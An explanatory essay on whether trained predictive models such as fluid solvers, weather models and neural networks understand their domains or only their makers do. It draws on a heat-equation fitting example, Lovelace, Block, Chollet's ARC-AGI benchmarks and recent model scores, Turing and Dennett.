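# Whether a trained predictive model understands its domain or only its makers do

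## What people put into a solver, a chess engine and a neural network

A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a forecast or a choice, such as the drag on a wing, Thursday's rainfall or the next move in a chess game. For most of the history of computing, people wrote these programs by hand from a theory of the domain. Many newer ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned to data.

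Building a program takes understanding, whether people write it by hand or train it. Nobody writes a usable fluid solver, for example, without knowing a fair amount about fluids. It is less clear whether any of that understanding ends up in the finished program. Most people would say it doesn't in a hand-written program, because the solver only does arithmetic and the engineer is the one who understands fluids. The answer is less obvious for a neural network. Nobody chose its numbers one by one, so one could credit the network with having found something out. But people did choose the data, the form of the network, the measure of success and the code that did the tuning, so one could also see the result as another solver, built less directly.

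### Programs written by hand

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the calculation of how liquids and gases move. A CFD solver usually starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to small parcels of fluid whose momentum changes under pressure, internal friction and outside forces. Almost no realistic flow has an exact solution, so the engineer divides space into a grid and time into short steps, and replaces each derivative in the equations with a difference between neighbouring grid values. *A guide to writing your first CFD solver* (Owkes, 2024) takes beginners through the parts of a solver, including an equation for pressure and a step that corrects the velocities. In a common scheme, the program first moves the velocities forward while ignoring pressure, which leaves too much fluid flowing into some cells and too little into others. It then solves for the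 pressure that would cancel these imbalances and uses it to correct the velocities. Someone had to realise that pressure could be used this way, while the computer just does the arithmetic. The code can be short, and *CFD Python* (Barba and Forsyth, 2018) gets students to a two-dimensional solver in twelve steps.

A numerical weather model is a fluid solver for the atmosphere with many other components added. One example is the Integrated Forecasting System, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* gives a grid spacing of nine kilometres for its main forecast, which is far too coarse to represent a single thundercloud. ECMWF uses formulas called parameterisations to describe the average effect of clouds, turbulence and other small processes on the larger scale. Separate models of the land surface, lakes, waves and ocean run alongside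 the atmosphere. People have to keep correcting the system. It tended to leave heavy rain in one place when real showers would have drifted inland from the sea, so they rewrote the scheme for convection and clouds. ECMWF put the new version into service in May 2026 and, on the same day, updated a neural network that makes its own forecasts (ECMWF, 2026).

A classical chess engine has two main parts, search and evaluation. The search generates the legal moves, the opponent's legal replies, and so on to some depth. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each line. A typical hand-written evaluation counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as about 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with small bonuses for things like a sheltered king. The engine then works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. If one reply refutes a move, alpha–beta pruning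 lets the engine skip the other replies. The code doesn't contain the reason why a knight is worth three pawns. Players settled on that figure through long experience, and programmers copied it in. Programmers also sometimes tuned the smaller bonuses automatically against the results of games, so some hand-written engines were also partly fitted to data.

### A formula with the numbers left blank

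A neural network is also a formula, but one whose numbers people leave blank. Its basic unit takes some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice gives

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Many such units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that with this choice of function the whole network amounts to a continuous surface made of many flat pieces. Training a network is therefore literally curve fitting, though with enough pieces the curve can be extremely complicated.

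To fill in the blanks, people first need an objective, a single number that measures how badly the current parameters do. For forecasts it is often the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Calculus gives the slope of that number with respect to every parameter, meaning how much the error would rise if the parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance against its slope and then repeats the whole calculation, often millions of times:

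new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

The people who train the network hold back some examples as test data. If the network does well on those too, it generalises, meaning it succeeds on cases outside its training data.

The human contribution to a neural network is mostly a training pipeline, which consists of the data, the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the objective and the optimisation code. The pipeline produces the trained artefact, which has fixed parameters. The pipeline always includes assumptions that favour some solutions over others before it processes any data. Researchers call such an assumption a prior, or an inductive bias.

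### Heat along a rod

A case with only three parameters allows a direct comparison between a program that somebody derived and a program that somebody trained. Take a thin metal rod and record its temperature u at evenly spaced points. Heat flows from hot to cold, and the equation for this is

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

where ν measures how readily the material spreads heat. The right-hand side is the curvature of the temperature profile, so a point that is hotter than the average of its neighbours cools down. Let Δx be the distance between points and Δt the length of a time step. Replacing the derivatives with differences gives

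(new − middle)/Δt = ν × (left − 2 × middle + right)/Δx²,

where "middle" is the point's present temperature and "left" and "right" are those of its neighbours. Rearranged, this becomes

new value = r × left + (1 − 2r) × middle + r × right, with r = νΔt/Δx².

If the material, the time step and the spacing give r = 0.2, the engineer's weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If one point starts at 100 degrees and the rest at zero, after one step that point is at 60 and each neighbour is at 20. The weights must add up to one because a rod at a uniform temperature has to stay at that temperature.

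Suppose a second person doesn't know the derivation but has a table of temperatures before and after each step. This person writes a network with one weight for each of the three temperatures, all starting at 0.5. In one row, the left neighbour is at 1 and the other two points are at 0. The network outputs 0.5, but the table has 0.2. The squared error is 0.09 and its slope with respect to the left weight is 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so a step size of 0.1 lowers that weight to 0.44. The other two weights don't change, because the temperatures they multiply are zero. Other rows correct those weights, and after enough rounds the three weights settle at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

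In *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026) trained a three-weight network on a fluid dragged along by a moving wall, where velocity spreads by the same equation as heat. They generated the training data with the textbook scheme, at r = 0.045125. The weights started at random values, and after training they were within about a millionth of the textbook values. The same weights also reproduced the solver's results for an oscillating wall, which had not been in the training data.

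Whether the fit works depends a good deal on how people set it up. In *Studying Shallow and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Learned Numerical Schemes*, Queiruga (2019) trained three weights on exact solutions of the heat equation, using squared error as the objective. After dividing out r and setting aside the middle point's own starting value, Queiruga obtained about 0.997, −1.995, 0.997, where theory gives 1, −2, 1. When Queiruga replaced squared error with a second network trained to tell predictions from real data, the weights were 1.398, −1.149, 1.401 in one run and different in the next.

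The data can also lead to the wrong weights. When Agyei-Baah and colleagues held both ends at zero and started from a smooth sine wave, four runs gave four different answers, among them 0.14, −0.38, 0.15, where the right one was again 1, −2, 1. A sine wave under this equation keeps its shape and shrinks by a constant factor, and a whole line of weight triples produces the right shrinkage, so the data could not determine which triple was correct. The researchers then added penalties for breaking the conditions that the textbook weights satisfy, and the fit recovered the right numbers. The penalty that fixes the overall rate of spreading was enough by itself.

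Even in the successful runs, the researchers had built substantial assumptions about the physics into the model by choosing to use three weights. They assumed that only immediate neighbours matter, that the rule is the same at every point, and that effects add. Only the values of the weights came from the data.

The data do contribute something of interest, though. Agyei-Baah and colleagues also trained the network on a simulation of 619,885 jostling molecules that did not have the diffusion equation written into it. The weights were 0.984, −1.96 and 0.976, which imply a viscosity of about 2.10, compared with an established value of 2.14. The fitting program had recovered a property of the fluid that nobody had entered into the simulation.

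### Doubling the grid

If the distance between the points on the rod doubles, r falls to a quarter of its old value, because Δx² is in its denominator. The right weights become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. A program that contains the formula calculates the new r, but one that contains only the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 spreads heat four times too fast. The point at 100 degrees drops to 60 in a single step when it should drop to 90.

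Whether the frozen numbers came from theory or from data makes no difference here. If an engineer derives 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 correctly but puts only those three numbers into the code, the program fails in exactly the same way as the fitted one, because it contains the formula's output for one case rather than the formula itself.

The formula also has limits. Halving the original spacing instead makes r 0.8 and the weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.8. A small ripple of alternating hot and cold points then grows by a factor of 2.2 at every step, and the calculation soon blows up. Numerical analysts know that this scheme is stable only when r is at most one half, so a competent engineer would shorten the time step. Even the better program lacks some of what the engineer knows, and it will shorten the step only if someone wrote in the check.

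Larger networks have the grid problem too. If a network is trained on a single grid spacing, data at a new spacing is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training data. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) trained the Fourier neural operator, a network that accepts input on any grid, at one resolution and tested it at others. On Navier–Stokes data, the error varied about tenfold with the test resolution. Penalizing violations of the governing equation did not fix this, but mixing a little high-resolution data into the training set helped substantially.

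Other networks may not fail in the same way. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) cites one kind of network that did work at unseen resolutions on some equations, and argues that ruling the ability out would take a proof that the error cannot fall below some level. A network that receives the spacing as an input and trains on rods of many spacings might also come to compute something close to r. The failure of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 involves only three fixed numbers, and people have to check case by case whether a large network resembles them.

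### Credit, intelligence and understanding

People who argue about such programs tend to treat three questions as one: who deserves credit for the result, where somebody exercised intelligence, and what, if anything, understands the domain now.

Credit is about responsibility and effort, and it spreads widely. For the fitted rod program, some of it surely goes to Joseph Fourier, who worked out the heat equation in the early nineteenth century, some to whoever took careful temperature readings, and perhaps not much to a student who downloaded a script and pressed return. The question about intelligence concerns the history of the program. With the derived weights, the thinking happened at the engineer's desk. With the fitted weights, a good part of it went into the choice of three neighbouring points, of squared error and of data that could settle the answer. (Whether the fitting itself counts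 as an exercise of intelligence is one of the things people disagree about.)

Knowing who deserves credit for a program and how it was made doesn't settle what understands the domain now without further argument. If the engineer retires and the last copy of the derivation is thrown away, the credit and the history stay the same, but it would be odd to conclude that something left in the building must understand heat. Concluding that a program understands nothing because people designed it would be just as hasty. That may be true of the rod program, but the conclusion still needs a premise about what understanding is, and people use the word in at least three senses.

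Sometimes "understands" means little more than "predicts reliably". In that sense, the frozen weights understand heat on one grid but not on another, and finding out where they do requires more tests.

A stronger sense of understanding requires a grasp of how quantities depend on one another, such as what changes, and by how much, if the spacing doubles or the rod is copper instead of steel. The program with the formula has some of this, since it computes r from ν, Δt and Δx. But it doesn't contain the reason r has that form, and it may not contain the stability limit. The frozen weights capture still less, though they do relate a point's next temperature to its neighbours' present ones. Grasp of dependencies comes in degrees, and a program can have it for some quantities but not others.

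Freeborn offers a definition that falls between these two senses and could apply to both machines and people. A system understands some property of its target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, when stable rules tie the model to the target, and when the model supports reliable prediction. Luck and memorised answers don't count. Taken literally, the definition seems to grant a little understanding even to three numbers. In Agyei-Baah and colleagues' main experiment, they replaced a table of some 4,000 velocities and also worked for a different flow. That may be a harmless result of letting understanding come in degrees, or a sign that the definition is too lenient. Freeborn claims only to give the dispute a workable meaning of the word, not to capture its everyday one.

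The everyday meaning of understanding often includes conscious comprehension. An engineer asks why the weights have to add up to one, thinks of a rod at an even temperature, and sees why. Changing the grid can reveal whether a program contains a certain dependency, but not whether there is any experience of seeing the point. So a person who thinks understanding requires experience can accept every result about the rod and still deny that any of these programs understands heat. If someone instead means a grasp of dependencies, they can credit the formula program with a little understanding without supposing that it feels anything.

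## The view that only the makers understand

The view that a program's understanding stays with its makers is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it, but in 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published a long set of notes on the design, and in the last of them she warned readers not to expect too much. The engine, she wrote, had no pretensions to originate anything. It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow a piece of mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate any new truth. Lovelace did think that people would learn from the engine, because rearranging a branch of mathematics to suit a machine would make them look at it afresh. On her account the discoveries would still be theirs. (Alan Turing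 later objected that machines often surprised him.)

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine for which the view seems plainly right. Its programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line, until the hour is up. The person would seem to be talking to a thoughtful partner on any subject, but the machine only matches and copies text. Block concluded that the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

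Nobody could build such a machine. If the person had just ten sensible things to say at each of thirty turns, the programmers would have to write 10³⁰ conversations. Block's argument required only that the machine be possible in principle, because he was arguing against people who defined intelligence by behaviour alone.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, makes a similar point about ordinary software in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He imagines an engineer who solves one task from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. The program gets that task right every time, but nobody expects it to solve a different one. It holds only the "crystallized output" of the engineer's thinking, and Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. For him, the intelligence lies in the engineer's ability to take on a vast range of other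 problems.

Scientific programs that people write by hand fit this description well. The engineer knows why the heated rod's weights add up to one, and people noticed ECMWF's misplaced showers and corrected the scheme. Everything such a program gets right comes from a decision that someone can explain, or could when they made it. Saying that the weather program also understands the weather would not help explain why its forecasts are good.

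Whenever a machine masters something that seemed to need thought, critics say it wasn't thinking after all, and Chollet thinks they are mostly right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, and the skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program reached the same skill in a different way. Some people suspect a double standard in the critics' response, which the writer Pamela McCorduck complained about and others call the "AI effect". Chollet thinks people who complain of moving goalposts are confusing the researchers' intelligence with the program they produced.

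This argument is about intelligence, so it needs a further step to reach a conclusion about understanding. A remark Chollet made in October 2025, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, could supply that step. Chollet wrote that understanding is "always self-built" and that people have to invent a concept for themselves, in some capacity, before they really understand it. He seems to have had students in mind, but if the same holds for programs, a hand-written solver understands nothing about fluids, because the people who wrote it did all the inventing.

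### The argument in four cases

Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program gives good answers because somebody used intelligence and knowledge of the domain to work them out.
2. The makers did that work.
3. The program only stores the results or carries them out, which takes no understanding.
4. So the makers understand the domain and the program does not.

All of this holds for a look-up table such as Block's machine, whose programmers composed every line it prints. It also holds for one of Chollet's examples, a chatbot whose author has written a fixed answer to each question.

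Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, is a harder case. Its makers wrote a procedure for choosing moves, but they didn't work out the moves, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands. One can repair it by saying that the makers worked out either the answers or a procedure for getting them. This seems fair, because whoever invented long division deserves some credit for quotients that nobody has calculated yet.

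The repair makes the argument depend more on premise 3. A proof on paper does nothing by itself, whereas Deep Blue produced moves that nobody had written down. Chollet answers that chess turned out not to need the general abilities that people bring to it. A machine can win through shortcuts that have little to do with human thinking, and after 1997 the researchers had learned how to build a chess program but not much about the mind. That is a good reason to deny that Deep Blue had general intelligence, but a weaker reason to deny that it had any grasp of chess, since a narrow grasp would also be no use outside board games.

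With a fitted formula, even the repaired premise is only half true. For the heated rod, people chose the form of the rule and the data supplied only the weights. They could have derived the weights from theory, so this may not matter much. But premise 1 also starts to fail with the viscosity that Agyei-Baah and colleagues recovered from simulated molecules. The figure was roughly right because of how the molecules behave, and nobody had worked it out beforehand. People who hold the view can accept this, since a thermometer also gives correct numbers that nobody worked out, and nobody thinks it understands temperature. The conclusion can still be true, but it no longer follows from these premises.

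The makers of a large trained network wrote a training pipeline, not the answers or the procedure. The pipeline produced parameters that no engineer chose and that engineers mostly can't read. Those parameters store the results of training rather than the results of the makers' thinking, because the makers never did that thinking. This is still so if premise 2 is stretched again to say, truly, that the makers worked out the answers, or the procedure, or a process for finding the procedure.

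If training counts as an intelligent process, something other than the makers did part of the intelligent work, and premise 2 is false. If it doesn't, a program can come to give good answers without anybody having worked them out, and premise 1 is false. So the argument, though very strong for the look-up table, doesn't apply to the trained network unless somebody adds the premise that whatever a designed process finds belongs to its designers. That premise might be reasonable as a rule about credit, but it is odd as a rule about understanding, because it implies that engineers understand a procedure they cannot describe.

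Chollet doesn't add that premise. He grants that a learning machine "certainly may be intelligent" but argues that learning from data doesn't guarantee intelligence.

### How to buy skill

His reason is that people can give a program skill at a task without giving it any ability to handle new tasks, either by building in their own knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data.

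Chollet describes a "locality-sensitive" hashtable to show how far data alone can go. It stores past cases with their answers and, given a new case, returns the answer to the most similar stored one. For the heated rod, suppose the table covers every combination of three neighbouring temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees, in steps of one degree. That takes 101³ entries, or about a million, each with the correct temperature one time step later. Any new case in this range is within half a degree of a stored case on all three temperatures. Because the true answer is a weighted average of the three, the table's answer is never off by more than half a degree. It would pass a test on thousands of cases that are not in the store.

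For a rod at an even 300 degrees, the nearest stored case is a rod at 100 degrees throughout, so the table returns 100. Another billion entries between 0 and 100 would not change that. The table generalises only locally, over distances that its makers fixed when they decided what counts as similar. The three fitted weights return the correct 300 because the people who set up the fit had already assumed a weighted sum. In that case, the wider generalisation came from the makers' own knowledge.

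Chollet says that a system as simple as a hashtable can "solve" any task for which people can generate unlimited data, such as a video game. In practice, the amount of data needed soon becomes unmanageable. A table covering every combination of twenty temperatures, each with about 100 possible values, would need about 10⁴⁰ entries.

If either knowledge or data can buy skill, then skill at a task the makers knew about in advance doesn't show intelligence. Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill instead. His definition involves four quantities. The *scope* is the range of tasks on which people assess the system. Its *priors* are whatever it knows about a task before it starts, including anything its makers built in. Its *experience* is the new, relevant information it receives about the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is, roughly, how far the cases it has to handle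 lie from the ones it has met. A system is more intelligent the more skill it gains on difficult tasks across the scope, for a given amount of priors and experience. (The full version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it.)

Suppose two programs reach the same strength at an unfamiliar board game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. By this measure, the program that needed a hundred games is more intelligent, unless its makers had filled it with knowledge of very similar games. For the same reason, the tasks in a good test must be new to both the program and its makers. Otherwise, the score reflects what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls "the developer's cleverness". ARC Prize is a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run such tests. The view that only the makers understand had lacked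 a way to find out how much ability remains when the makers could not have prepared the answers, and these tests provide one.

A low score on Chollet's measure of intelligence does not rule out understanding. An engineer who can no longer learn anything new after a brain injury would score close to zero, but she might still be able to explain why the pressure drops where a pipe narrows. Most people would say that she understands fluids. Similarly, a network with fixed parameters could score very low and still capture how the quantities in its domain depend on one another.

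### Deep learning in 2019

When Chollet published the definition, he thought that the neural networks of the time were much like the hashtable. They could reach almost any level of skill, but only where people could supply examples densely enough. One of his main examples was OpenAI Five, a system that played a reduced version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters out of more than 100. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. But after OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably. Chollet also cited a report that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive a car by imitation.

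He left open the possibility that later methods would generalise more strongly. He said that persuading him would take a measurement of generalisation that controlled for priors and experience, and that another victory at a video game would not be enough. To make that measurement, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is now the first version of a series called ARC-AGI.

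### Results on ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions people are born with or learn very early, so that language and schooling should give no advantage.

For years this supported Chollet's verdict. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that scores took four years to rise from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Unlike the earlier models, o3 generated long chains of reasoning before it answered. Chollet called the result surprising and important, and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had. By November 2026 several models had reached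 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC Prize runs an annual contest on it in which programs must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24.03%. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

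Developers may have obtained some of this skill in the way Chollet warned about. The 2025 winners relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. Chollet also believed that OpenAI had spent tens of millions that year on training models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, with extra puzzles generated from the public ones. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", according to a passage quoted in March 2026 in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. One of the weaker entries might even do better under his definition. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It presumably had far less prior knowledge than a large language model does.

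ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It puts a model into small turn-based games without stating the rules or the goal, so the model has to discover them by trying things. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reached 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often worked out correctly what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

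The scores were very different a few months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for that model from September 2026, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from move to move. Faisal's figures for December show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the richer harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

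Someone who thinks that only the makers understand could point to the harness, which people wrote and which added some thirty points. They could also cite Frieder's contest system, which scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) credits this result to many separate choices about design and training. That is a great deal of human work and deserves credit, but the system, not its makers, worked out the rules of the test games. Its parameters had not been trained on those games, and it found the rules during play by trying short runs of actions and keeping files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

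The test also measures experience, one of Chollet's four quantities, fairly directly. Each action in a game adds experience, so needing fewer actions means learning faster. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions for each level. With the richer harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. The action count doesn't account for priors, though. Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of other material, and the scores don't measure how much of it resembled the games.

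In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet still held that large-scale pretraining, the initial training of a model on a huge body of data, had stopped producing gains in true generalisation. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

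### What is left of the argument

According to The Decoder, Chollet saw only two possible positions when ARC-AGI-3 came out. One was that AGI is possible, in which case such a system would eventually solve the games, because ordinary people can. The other was that AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. The second position is close to Lovelace's, and the results count heavily against it, at least for small games with fixed rules, because nobody reprogrammed the models for each new game.

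Models that play ARC-AGI-3 also complicate the comparison with ink and paper. Their parameters are fixed, but while they run they pick up skills they didn't have when the game began. In 2019 it was natural to think of training as the process that acquired skill and of the trained model as its output. In one set of runs, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote maze_solver.py, then programs for combat and moving patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. By Chollet's own reasoning, maze_solver.py is no more intelligent than paper, and the intelligence belongs to the process that produced it, which was largely Astra's because no engineer wrote the program.

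None of this applies to a network that only forecasts the weather or only plays chess. Such a network doesn't acquire new skills while it runs, and nobody can give it an ARC-AGI puzzle, so Chollet's case against calling it intelligent is as strong as it was in 2019. Whether it understands the weather or chess is a separate question because, like the injured engineer, it could understand one domain without being able to learn another.

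## The view that origin does not settle the matter

People don't design their own brains. Natural selection produced the general plan, and parents, teachers and textbooks shape each brain further. Most people would still say that an engineer understands why pressure drops where a pipe narrows, even though she probably got the idea from a lecturer and didn't choose the strengths of the connections between her neurons.

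The argument from parity turns cases like hers against the view that only the makers understand. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a system can't understand anything when processes outside its control made it what it is, then people understand nothing.
2. People do understand some things.
3. So a system's having been made that way doesn't rule out understanding.

The argument is valid, and few people would reject the second premise. Critics dispute the first because evolution and schools differ from a training pipeline in several ways that might matter.

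### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) gave an early version of the argument in reply to Lovelace's remark that a machine originates nothing. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not just grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. He agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself. But the Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer, including one that learns, if such a computer is possible.

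Turing also thought that people underrate the work of drawing consequences. They assume that a mind that has the facts immediately sees everything that follows from them, so a machine that works out the consequences adds nothing. This is clearly false for fluids, since people wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations in the nineteenth century and still did not know what the weather would do.

Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about 10⁹ binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, even if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it, which seemed quicker. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

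Turing expected the first attempts to fail and compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. The experimenter should be faster than natural selection, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

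Turing considered educating the machine with rewards and punishments but saw that they carry very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before finding the text. So he wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to count as a success.

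Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, while still being able to predict some of its behaviour. He thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The people who train large networks today are in much the same position. But Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and his question about the planted seed shifts the burden of proof to those who think origin settles the matter but doesn't show that they are wrong.

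### A robot built to carry a sleeper

Lovelace worried about originality, but philosophers have argued more about meaning. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it that way. Philosophers call this derived content, as opposed to original content, which a thought is supposed to have in its own right. If a weather program has only derived content, its numbers are about rain only for the forecaster, and it is hard to see how the program could understand rain.

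In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a US quarter. If its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin produces the same state, that state now registers the local coin, and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, the heated rod model's weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 can be about heat or about a fluid beside a moving wall, depending on who is using them.

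Dennett defended thinking machines by arguing that human content is derived too. He made the argument most fully in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he imagines someone who wants to see the year 2401 and arranges to be frozen in a capsule until then. The capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years. A fixed installation would be cheap, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule.

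The sleeper can't give instructions while unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise danger and deal with other robots carrying other sleepers and competing for the same supplies. Some may be useful allies and others may exploit it, and the robot will often have to decide quickly with poor information. It will form secondary goals that its builder never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

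Dennett imagines a robot built to protect a person during a long hibernation. On the view that artefacts have only derived content, the robot's internal states get whatever meaning they have from the sleeper, however far its projects drift from the sleeper's interests. Dennett calls this "client centrism" and applies it to people. Biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe bodies as survival machines that evolved because they helped genes to replicate. By the same reasoning, human thoughts get their meaning from genes, which have no minds and so mean nothing by it. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to reject the idea that derived meaning can't be real, and Dennett recommends accepting that the robot's meanings would be as real as ours.

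Many philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical to take seriously. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett replied that the biology behind it was uncontroversial and that people disagreed only about its importance. That is true but doesn't fully make his case, because the importance is what is in dispute.

The robot is also a much better candidate for original content than most predictive models. Dennett credits it with real meaning because it interacts with its surroundings in many ways and is skilled at protecting and controlling itself. He says that simpler survival machines, such as plants, never reach that level. A network that predicts tomorrow's pressure map from today's has no supplies to find and nothing to protect. So someone who accepts Dennett's view of the robot could still deny that the network's numbers are about the weather in their own right.

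### Competence without comprehension

Dennett thought that something can do a task well without grasping what it is doing and why. In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, he calls this "competence without comprehension" and credits both Charles Darwin and Turing with discovering it. Before electronic computers, people did long calculations for a living, and Turing saw how to break their work into steps so simple that whatever carried them out didn't need to know what arithmetic was. Schools encourage the opposite idea, that comprehension has to come first.

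Evolution supplies many more examples. Suppose a bird lays four eggs because that is the most chicks it can feed in a good season. A biologist can discover this reason, but neither the bird nor anything else had to think of it. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990).

The distinction between competence and comprehension makes it risky to infer understanding from success, even in animals that resemble us. The primatologist Frans de Waal had argued that if chimpanzees behave socially as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are involved. Dennett (2019) agreed but advised setting that assumption aside, because competence without comprehension is found everywhere in nature. The same caution applies to an accurate weather model. Its accuracy establishes competence, which is "understanding" in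 the weakest sense, reliable prediction.

Dennett thought comprehension builds up gradually out of competences, rather than being a separate ingredient, just as new species emerge without a first member. The mindless steps inside a program therefore don't show that the whole program lacks comprehension, because brains consist of mindless steps too. Dennett also thought it a mistake to look for the exact point at which real understanding begins. He may be right, but this means the distinction between competence and comprehension provides no sharp test of whether a particular network understands.

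### When a history counts as evidence

The argument about origins has become an argument about evidence in the case of language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. When a chatbot gives an answer that looks thoughtful, a sceptic replies that it only reflects the model's training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this way of debunking claims about minds. It treats facts about training and facts about mechanism together, so the objection that a model "is just multiplying matrices" also counts as debunking.

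Some of these stories are meant to make a mental explanation unnecessary, because the training already accounts for the behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues think such a story succeeds only if it is incompatible with the mental explanation and is the better of the two.

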